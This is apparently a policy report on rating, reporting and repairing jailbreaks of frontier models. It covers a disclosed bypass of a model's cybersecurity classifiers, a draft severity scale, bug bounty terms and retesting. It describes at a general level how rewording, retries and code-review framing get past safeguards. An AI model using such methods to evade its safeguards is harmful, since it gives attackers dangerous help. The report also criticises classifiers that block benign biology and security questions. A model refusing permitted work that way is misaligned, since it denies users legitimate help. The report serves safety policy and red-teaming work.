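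If these results are right, the specific outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker almost nothing new. Even a perfect classifier might not have made much difference, because the Claude apps pass blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which could identify the same flaws. Opus 4.8 might then have given much the same answer, unless its own safeguards stopped it.

The comparison shows that Amazon's demonstration was unimpressive, but not that the technique would fail on harder flaws. Amazon's researchers may have stopped at easy flaws because those were enough to prove their point. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". That is true of the reported results, but the technique might still expose such capabilities in further testing.

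"Could identify the same vulnerabilities" also covers a wide range of performance. A model that finds a flaw in one run out of 50 can identify it, but an attacker who doesn't know the flaw exists has to check the false alarms from the other 49 runs. A tester who knows the answer may also unintentionally make the task easier, for example by giving the weaker model only the relevant file. Anthropic did not publish the prompts, the number of attempts or each model's success rate, so readers can't tell how close the weaker models came to Fable 5.

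A better test would start with flaws that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't. The tester would apply Amazon's technique to the launch version of Fable 5 and count how many of those flaws the model found. A high count would support the officials' claim that the technique unlocked Mythos 5's abilities, while a count near zero would support Anthropic. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could have run such a test, but its published verdict addressed only the strength of the safeguards, not the comparison with weaker models.

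Anthropic ran the comparison itself. It worked with Amazon and the government while reviewing the evidence, and both would have had good reason to object to an obvious error. Their involvement offers some reassurance, but much less than an independent test with published results would.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's explanation for the bypass depends on how it sets its cybersecurity classifiers. Many cyber skills are dual-use, meaning attackers and defenders both need them. Anthropic therefore sorts requests into four categories.

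| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
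| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, responding to a security incident | Allow, although some false alarms occur |

Fable 5's cautious classifiers block some harmless and low-risk requests because they don't look clearly safe. These blocked requests make up the safety margin. A wider margin catches more disguised attacks but also blocks more legitimate work, and Fable 5's was much wider than any earlier Claude model's.

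The classifier blocks some harmless requests as a safety margin, so a user who tricks it into allowing ordinary code review has bypassed a safeguard without getting dangerous help. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. By that definition, any reported jailbreak that reaches dangerous help is more serious, whether it is narrow or universal.

This distinction makes a raw count of jailbreaks misleading. If a developer widens the margin, the classifier blocks more harmless requests, so testers have more chances to get something "forbidden" out of the model. Reported jailbreaks could then rise even as dangerous help becomes harder to get.

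The distinction is harder to apply to vulnerabilities. Finding a flaw may or may not count as high-risk, depending on whether other models could find it too. A classifier can't determine this from a request to review code, so Anthropic has to guess before the review begins, then decide afterwards whether the result was dangerous.

Amazon's exploit demonstration is harder to classify as a minor jailbreak than the rest of the report. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks automatic exploit generation. Code that demonstrates a minor, known flaw may be far from a usable weapon, and Anthropic allows that minor jailbreaks can sometimes reach "ambiguously harmful behavior". But Fable 5 was supposed to block this type of request, so Anthropic can call the demonstration minor only on the grounds that it gave an attacker little help.

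Defenders bear much of the burden of a wide margin. In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's threat-research group, Bianco (2026) says that increasingly restrictive models hamper security teams during live incidents, while attackers face no such constraint. Anthropic lists incident response as a benign use, so any such blocks by Fable 5 would be mistakes rather than policy. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports an example from its own research, when the classifier switched the writer to Opus 4.8 after he asked Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks.

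### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had begun developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The idea comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. The CJS scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

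A rater first scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. A top score requires expert-level output, or a significant acceleration of experts' work, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** is how many distinct targets and kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores zero.
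- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known jailbreak technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets zero.

Anthropic distinguishes a jailbreak's capability gain, which concerns skill at hacking, from its ease of weaponization, which concerns skill at getting a language model to cooperate. A jailbreak could require an expert prompter and still produce output that helps only novice hackers. Unreliable output also lowers the capability gain, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out the few correct answers.

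The rater adds the four scores to get an initial level. Adding makes more sense if each point multiplies the risk rather than increasing it by a fixed amount. For example, if one point triples the risk, two more points mean nine times the risk. Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", which fits this reading.

A zero score would then leave the risk unchanged instead of eliminating it, since 3⁰ is 1. A jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could still get points for being broad, easy and widely known. To avoid this, the draft has a separate rule that any jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring.

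For any other jailbreak, raters may raise the initial level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic's examples of reasons to raise it include a single output that is dangerous enough on its own, a weakness that will take a long time to repair, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse in combination with another. The ban on lowering the level limits a developer's ability to play down an embarrassing result after the scoring. But a developer can still choose low scores in the first place, and the zero rule makes the capability score especially useful to anyone who wants a low rating.

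The top and bottom levels are fairly intuitive. Anthropic's examples include a public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, rated CJS-4, and a database attack taken from common tutorials, rated CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

### The same jailbreak at two dates

Anthropic illustrates why timing matters with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a logging component used in a vast number of Java programs. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding it at that time, when no other tool or model could, and a present-day model finding it again.

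In December 2021, the capability gain from a jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell would be very high, because an attacker would learn of a way into systems around the world that nobody was yet defending. If the jailbreak worked only for this flaw and its discoverer kept it secret, it would score zero for both breadth and discoverability. The initial level could therefore badly understate the danger, but the rater could raise it because Log4Shell would then be a new, critical and hard-to-find vulnerability in widely used software.

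Today, the flaw is well known and every vulnerability scanner detects it, so the jailbreak adds no capability. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak falls to CJS-0 even if the technique is public and works on the first try. The model's behavior is the same in both cases, but the rating drops because other available tools have improved. The ban on lowering a level applies only within one assessment, so a new assessment can reach a lower level.

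A moving baseline is sensible for estimating added harm, but it has the awkward effect of lowering severity scores as more developers neglect their safeguards. If a rival's equally capable model is easy to jailbreak, and raters count what attackers can get from it, a jailbreak of a well-defended model adds little and receives a low score. FAR.AI's estimate that Grok 4.5 could be broken for about $58 shows that this concern isn't purely theoretical, though it applies only if Grok's hacking ability matches the other model's.

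### Scoring Amazon's finding

The published facts allow only a rough score. The table applies the draft scale first to what Anthropic reported and then to what officials claimed.

| Axis | If Anthropic is right | If the officials are right |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker models matched the results | High, because users could reach Mythos 5's full cyber abilities |
| Breadth | Above zero, because the technique found more than one flaw | High, because those abilities cover many kinds of attack |
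| Ease of weaponization | Mixed, because the prompting was simple but only one flaw came with exploit code | Probably high |
| Discoverability | Moderate or high, because the method resembled ordinary code review | High, because six companies found a workaround within days |
| Resulting level | CJS-0 | High or critical |

CJS-0 is the most defensible score on the public evidence, because Anthropic's comparison is the only published test of capability gain. Confidence in that score should be moderate at best, since the comparison covered the flaws Amazon reported and not the hardest ones Amazon's technique could reach.

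The score is also unusually sensitive to a small change in the capability gain rating. If weaker models had matched most of the results but needed many more attempts, a rater might reasonably give one point for capability gain instead of zero. The other three axes would then count, and two of them look fairly high even on Anthropic's description, because a technique that amounts to asking for code to be fixed takes little skill and is easy to rediscover. Anthropic cited these features to make the jailbreak sound harmless, but they would then raise its score.

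The scale would have helped identify what the parties disagreed about in June, though it can't settle a factual disagreement like that one. They could have argued about whether the technique gave access to abilities that weaker models lack, which can be tested, rather than whether "jailbreak" or "serious" was the right word.

### Weaknesses of a CVSS for jailbreaks

Critics draw most of their objections from twenty years of experience with CVSS. Resilient Cyber points out that a CVSS score describes how bad a flaw could be in theory, regardless of whether anyone is exploiting it or can reach the affected system. It cites research finding that organisations relying on severity scores alone do no better than if they picked flaws to fix at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based repair deadlines with a decision process that considers such circumstances.

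Anthropic's scale partly avoids this, because two of its axes estimate how quickly a jailbreak could become a real problem, but none records whether attackers are already using it. Anthropic does mention active use when describing the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to devastate power grids or banks, and promises to start countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. But developers see most evidence of active use in their own monitoring, so an outside rater would depend on them for it.

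The same article argues that severity should depend on where the model is deployed. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent with access to a company's production systems. This criticism is fair when the attacker wants to misuse the model's access. It applies less to the Amazon case, where the concern was that an attacker would use Fable 5's help elsewhere, which requires only an ordinary account.

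The draft also gives researchers a mixed incentive. A jailbreak scores zero on discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and publishing it raises the score. This reflects the immediate risk correctly, because fewer people can use a secret technique. But the developer may rate a responsibly reported jailbreak lower, and treat it as less urgent, than if the researcher had posted it online.

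### Who should assign the score?

Developers currently make most of these judgements about their own products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that AI companies listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity. Resilient Cyber warns that a severity scale will lack credibility if the companies it applies to control it. It prefers a neutral standards body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance. OWASP is already developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The article's author discloses that he is a founding member of that project, as is Anthropic, so he isn't entirely disinterested either.

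CNAS proposes that two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and rate its severity before anyone decides on a response. The response could range from a simple repair to identity checks or withdrawal of the model. CNAS published this plan on June 26, four days before Anthropic first outlined its own, and suggested four different axes for rating severity.

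| CNAS axis | What it measures | Closest CJS axis |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, one subject or several subjects | Breadth |
| Depth | Whether it works for one message, a conversation or a long task that the model carries out itself | None |
| Unlocks | How dangerous the resulting help is, and whether it was already available | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | How many people can obtain or reproduce it | Discoverability, and partly ease of weaponization |

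Depth is a useful addition because a real cyberattack usually takes many steps. CNAS notes that, according to Fable 5's model card, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agentic tasks within days. By this measure, the institute's jailbreak appears more serious than what is publicly known of Amazon's technique. Anthropic disclosed the institute's progress at launch, but it was Amazon's report that led to the withdrawal. On the public record, the response didn't match the severity of the jailbreaks, though officials may have had private evidence that justified it.

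A government rating would avoid the developer's conflict of interest, but it might not be better explained. In June, the Commerce Department imposed the strictest measure available without telling Anthropic in the directive what its specific concern was. CNAS's plan would improve on that mainly by requiring officials to reproduce the attack and compare models first. They would also have to publish enough of their reasoning for others to check the result, without publishing the attack itself.

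The industry was still working on a common standard in November. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed its own CVSS-style system (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. A shared method would let developers compare results, but this one doesn't resolve the objection about self-assessment, because the Forum represents the companies whose models would be scored.

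### Harms other than cyberattack

Anthropic's draft covers only cyberattacks, and its method would need changes for other subjects. CNAS's axes are general enough to include biological and chemical weapons, but CNAS doesn't provide levels or example scores. OWASP's system covers a much wider range of problems, such as corrupted training data, and focuses first on AI agents.

Capability gain is a sensible axis for biological weapons, but it is much harder to measure than for exploit code. A tester can run exploit code and see whether it works, while checking instructions for making a pathogen takes specialist judgement or laboratory work, some of which would be too dangerous to carry out. Raters would therefore often have to score the most important axis without a direct test.

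Capability gain can be the wrong starting point for scoring image jailbreaks. If a jailbroken model produces a sexualised picture of a real person, that person suffers much the same harm whether or not another program could have made it. Under the CJS rules, though, the jailbreak would score zero if an equally capable program existed. A scale for images would have to count the harm in the output itself, how many such pictures the technique could produce, and how easily others could copy the technique.

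## How do findings reach developers, and do the repairs hold?

A rater can score a jailbreak only after someone has reported it and someone else has reproduced it. Many findings are never scored because the tester doesn't know where to send them or the developer doesn't accept jailbreak reports. After a report arrives, the developer controls nearly every later step.

| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
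|---|---|---|
| Report | The tester sends the method and sample answers | The tester, if the developer has a channel |
| Confirmation | Staff try to reproduce the result | The developer |
| Grading | Staff decide how serious the jailbreak is | The developer, usually by its own rubric |
| Repair | Staff change a safeguard, the model or who may use it | The developer, which also sets the timetable |
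| Retest | Someone attacks the repaired product | The developer, testers it invites, or anyone with an account |
| Publication | The finding becomes public | The tester, unless a secrecy agreement gives the developer a veto |

Governments can also take part in repairs and retests, as US officials did after the Amazon report on Fable 5 reached them.

Reports often lack the details that staff need to reproduce a jailbreak. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Developers need to know the model's version, the access route and the tester's location, but most of the systems collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Safeguards can differ between the app and the API, so staff who don't know which one the tester used may test the wrong configuration and fail to reproduce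 the jailbreak.

Complete reports can also be hard to confirm. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that the same input may not reliably produce the same answer. When staff can't reproduce a result, they don't know whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the flaw appears only once in a hundred tries. At that rate, they would need about 300 failed attempts in a row before they could reasonably dismiss the report. A tester can save them much of this work by stating how many attempts succeeded and failed.

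OpenAI's public safety bounty accepts certain prompt injections only if they work at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). Such an attack has at least about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. The same rule would suit jailbreaks poorly, because an attacker who needs only one answer can keep trying.

### Where a tester can send a jailbreak

The main channels in 2026 differed widely in who could use them and on what terms.

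| Channel | Who can use it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Anyone | No payment, no secrecy agreement |
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Applicants it accepts | Up to $35,000, with a secrecy agreement |
| Anthropic's public form for biology jailbreaks | Anyone | No payment mentioned |
| OpenAI's private bounties | Applicants it accepts, while a campaign is open | Payment, with a secrecy agreement |
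| Google's in-product feedback | Any user | No acknowledgement |
| xAI's safety email address | Anyone | Separate from the paid bounty |
| Meta's bounty | Excludes jailbreaks | Pays only for privacy and security flaws |

Anthropic opened its cyber programme around the time of Fable 5's return, on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, testers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. They suspect that Anthropic was so open because the government had just forced Fable 5 off the market, and they would like the same terms for biology. Biology's less open terms may also be partly due to the subject, since a leaked protocol for growing a pathogen could do harm long after Anthropic blocked the jailbreak that produced it.

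The biology programme is far more restrictive. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers universal jailbreaks of the classifiers that guard against biological threats. Participants get free access to a copy of the latest model with its live classifiers, and a set of harmful questions that the jailbreak must get the model to answer. Every submission therefore faces the same test, which is an advantage over launch-week claims. Anthropic uses an internal rubric to grade the answers for detail and accuracy, and has sole discretion over what to pay.

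Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's consent to disclose a jailbreak, even after a repair, but Anthropic may publish anything participants submit.

Anyone can submit a universal jailbreak that yields information on biological threats through Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate slightly when they write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere to safely disclose a jailbreak for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But the form doesn't cover narrow jailbreaks or chemical weapons, and Anthropic promises no reply or timetable for submissions.

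OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public bounty program for safety flaws, although it may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a specific fix. It also runs private campaigns on specific subjects such as biological risk, and researchers must apply when one opens. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote terms under which a nondisclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

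Google also leaves jailbreaks out of its bounty. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* exclude harmful uses of AI that other tools already allow, which resembles giving no reward for a jailbreak that adds no capability. Google relies on two reporting tools in its products, both of which Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried. One is a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe". The other is a form for reporting unlawful content, which warns that Google may take no action. Neither lets a tester explain how a jailbreak works, so Google's staff might see one harmful answer without learning that the same method can produce hundreds more.

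xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, pays between $250 and $20,000 for ordinary security flaws but directs jailbreaks to a separate email address. On xAI's *Trust & Safety* page, the company promises to take every report seriously. Barton-Cooper tested that promise in October 2025 by reporting a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. xAI's staff may still have read the report and acted on it, but the reply gave him no way to know.

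Meta's programme has long had a similar gap. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes Meta's bounty as covering privacy and security problems, such as extracting a model's training data. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still listed Meta among the companies that exclude jailbreaks from their bounties.

### Secrecy, self-grading and Google's objection

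Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to secrecy agreements with no end date. Under coordinated disclosure, the older custom in software security, a researcher keeps a flaw private for a few months while the company fixes it, but can warn others who are affected. An open-ended agreement removes that deadline. It also leaves unclear whether a researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models may tell more than one of them.

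Their other main complaint is that developers grade the reports themselves, often using rubrics that outsiders can't see. Even FAR.AI has no guarantee that developers will act on its findings, and developers alone decide when to make repairs.

After a developer repairs a model, a reworded version of the jailbreak may still work. That risk can justify withholding the prompt and the harmful answers, but it is a weak reason to stop a researcher from saying that a universal jailbreak existed and how long the repair took. It is an even weaker reason to keep the finding from governments or other affected developers.

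Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that fear of lawsuits makes companies slow to acknowledge reports, since a written record could later help prove negligence. The incentive is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that it explains xAI's silence or any other case.

Google excludes jailbreaks from its AI bug bounty program because, it says, fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It still encourages researchers to report them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. OpenAI gave a similar reason on an earlier version of its bounty page, saying that model safety problems are not discrete bugs it can fix directly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after the defender has seen only a few examples.

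Both sides are partly right. Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique within weeks, so a company can fix at least some jailbreaks quickly. The general weakness is much harder to remove, as the UK AI Security Institute's repeated jailbreaks show. But Google's argument is mostly about whether a bounty is the right tool. A company that expects a fix to take years still needs detailed reports, and it could acknowledge them without paying.

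### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading rubrics, accept reports all year and allow researchers to describe a jailbreak in general terms after a repair or a fixed waiting period. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse. It would take reports from vetted researchers, grade them by a common rubric with help from outside specialists, and notify all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The companies would fund the bounties and have a limited time to make repairs. The clearinghouse would then help the researcher publish, and would report how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

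The proposal copies the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. CERT/CC gives companies time to prepare a fix before it publishes an advisory, but no single company can suppress the finding forever.

Part of such a system already exists in FLARE-AI, a tool for sending one report to many recipients, which Longpre and colleagues built after their survey. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) note in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a universal jailbreak may concern a dozen organisations, and that filling in all their forms could take a day or more. A FLARE-AI user fills in six required fields and any relevant optional ones. The software then produces a standardised report and preselects recipients, and the user can change the selection.

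One possible recipient of findings is CERT/CC. Its experts review reports from FLARE-AI and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. CERT/CC's experts can also issue a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software flaw.

When FLARE-AI launched on July 1, 2026, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It doesn't pay researchers and can't make developers respond. It helps most with duplicated paperwork, which is a real obstacle but not the one that stopped Barton-Cooper, who had found and used xAI's address.

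CERT/CC's approach also fits jailbreaks less well than it fits software. Once customers have installed a patch, publishing the details of the old flaw does them little harm. A jailbreak published after one developer's repair may still work on another company's model, or on downloaded copies of an open one. A fixed deadline puts useful pressure on developers, but the full prompt may still be unsafe to publish when the deadline expires. Barton-Cooper and Gleave partly address this by keeping the full prompts and harmful outputs secret. Their clearinghouse would also have to protect a collection of working attacks on many companies' models, which criminals would want to steal.

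Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can already share findings privately under an agreement the Forum brokered. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to know how much the members use the agreement. Anthropic has separately promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to have staff watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

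### What developers change

A developer that has confirmed a jailbreak can retrain a classifier, retrain the model, act against accounts or restrict access. Each has different drawbacks.

Retraining a classifier is often the faster technical fix because it doesn't require changing the main model. Anthropic announced its new classifier for Fable 5 on June 30, 18 days after the government's directive. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic published no figure for the increase in blocked harmless coding requests, so outsiders can't weigh that increase against the repair's benefit.

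Retraining the model can remove a weakness that a classifier only covers. OpenAI's update to GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's pre-release tests seems to be an example. Retraining tends to be slower, because the developer has to check that it hasn't damaged the model's other abilities or introduced another weakness.

Developers can suspend an attacker's account almost immediately, but the jailbreak remains available to everyone else. They may also suspend honest testers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and that promises not to punish good-faith security research may not clearly cover jailbreaks.

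Restricting access works against every technique at once, but it also restricts legitimate users. The June withdrawal of Fable 5 was the extreme case. Access tiers for vetted users are a milder option. For example, Anthropic now has a verification programme that loosens biology safeguards for life-science professionals on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

### Over-refusal and the biology classifier

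Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, to avoid delaying the whole model while it refined one classifier. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* uses the question "What is protein?" to show how strict the filters were. The blocks also hindered independent testers. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

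Anthropic took about two months to correct this. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the set of rules that separates permitted from blocked content, and described harmless uses in more detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and tested it again. On August 7, Anthropic announced that biology questions now triggered a switch to the weaker model about 85% less often. Fable 5 could answer more questions about symptoms, lab results and clinical work, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the switch.

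Some of the earlier blocks were intended, so an 85% drop in blocked requests doesn't mean an 85% drop in mistakes. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research questions. It gives no miss rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell whether the update let more dangerous requests through. Anthropic had also published only the benefit of the July classifier, reporting the improvement in security but not the harm to users.

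Public complaints can produce a change much faster than that. According to Understanding AI, the day after launch Anthropic dropped the secrecy around its safeguard against frontier AI development and said it would openly switch affected users to Opus 4.8. That required a new policy for handling flagged requests, which is much simpler than teaching a classifier to recognise them.

### Does the repair hold?

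The figure of over 99% applies to the specific technique Amazon's researchers described. If 1% of attempts got through, an attacker could succeed by retrying. Anthropic says the answers in the remaining cases aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. It doesn't say how many attempts it tested or whether it tried reworded versions.

Rewording the prompt is the obvious way around a narrow repair. In VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, Pliny claimed that no developer had fully patched any of Pliny's jailbreaks, and that when people said a prompt had stopped working, a few retries or small changes in wording were enough to make it work again. The interview dates from the time of GPT-4o, before Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their current classifiers, so the claim may not hold for their newest models.

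More recent cases show that developers can at least stop the exact attack someone reports. Willison describes a paper whose researchers extracted hidden reasoning from several companies' models. All the companies acknowledged the report, and the researchers said they could no longer carry out the same attacks afterwards, though their statement doesn't cover new variants.

Penligent reports that the UK institute found universal jailbreaks in every pre-launch round of GPT-5.6 testing. If OpenAI made repairs between rounds, they didn't stop skilled testers from finding another jailbreak. Any repairs could still have been worthwhile by denying less skilled attackers a method that already worked.

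*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) provides some evidence on how long old jailbreaks keep working. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, tries its catalogue of known jailbreaks on each new model. It found 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5 on its first day. Hall expected the last figure to rise once Fable 5 returned and researchers could test it for longer.

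The fall from 130 to 11 is large enough to suggest a real improvement, but there are reasons to be cautious about the figures. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue, the number of attempts or the rule for counting a success. He also doesn't explain how 0DIN made sure that Opus 4.8 hadn't written some of the answers credited to Fable 5. He blames Pliny's jailbreak for the model's suspension, although the suspension followed the Amazon report. The 11 may also include jailbreaks that nobody had reported to Anthropic, which would be evidence of undiscovered weaknesses rather than failed repairs.

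A clearer example of an old technique surviving a new release is the public DeepSeek-V3.2 jailbreak that FAR.AI reused successfully against V4-Pro.

A convincing test of a repair would use variants of the original technique that the repair's developers had never seen. Testers could reword the technique, translate it, spread it over several messages or combine it with others, and keep these variants private until the repair was finished. If 300 of these variants all failed, the upper limit on their success rate would be about 1%, or somewhat higher if they tended to fail together.

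They would also need harmless requests that resemble the attack, to measure over-refusal. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* put harmless academic questions to Fable 5 and counted how many the classifier blocked, with Opus 4.8 as a comparison. The same kind of test on coding requests, before and after July 1, would have supplied the figure Anthropic left out.

Outsiders need to do some of this retesting because developers have an interest in declaring a problem solved. Such retests have produced little public evidence. The US government judged Fable 5's repair favourably but gave no success rate for variants, and the UK institute never got to check GPT-5.5's final safeguards. Anthropic has promised to share new safeguards with the US government for independent testing, but has not promised this to the researchers who report jailbreaks.

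The result of a single retest also goes out of date when the developer changes a classifier or replaces the model, as Fable 5.1's weaker score in the Italian institute's test suggests. Testers therefore have to repeat old attacks after each major update and record when they ran them.

Too few repair times are public to compare developers. Anthropic took 18 days to make its repair, but it was under exceptional pressure, with its main product off the market. The BBC retested models after four months and found most of them more resistant, but couldn't tell when they had changed.
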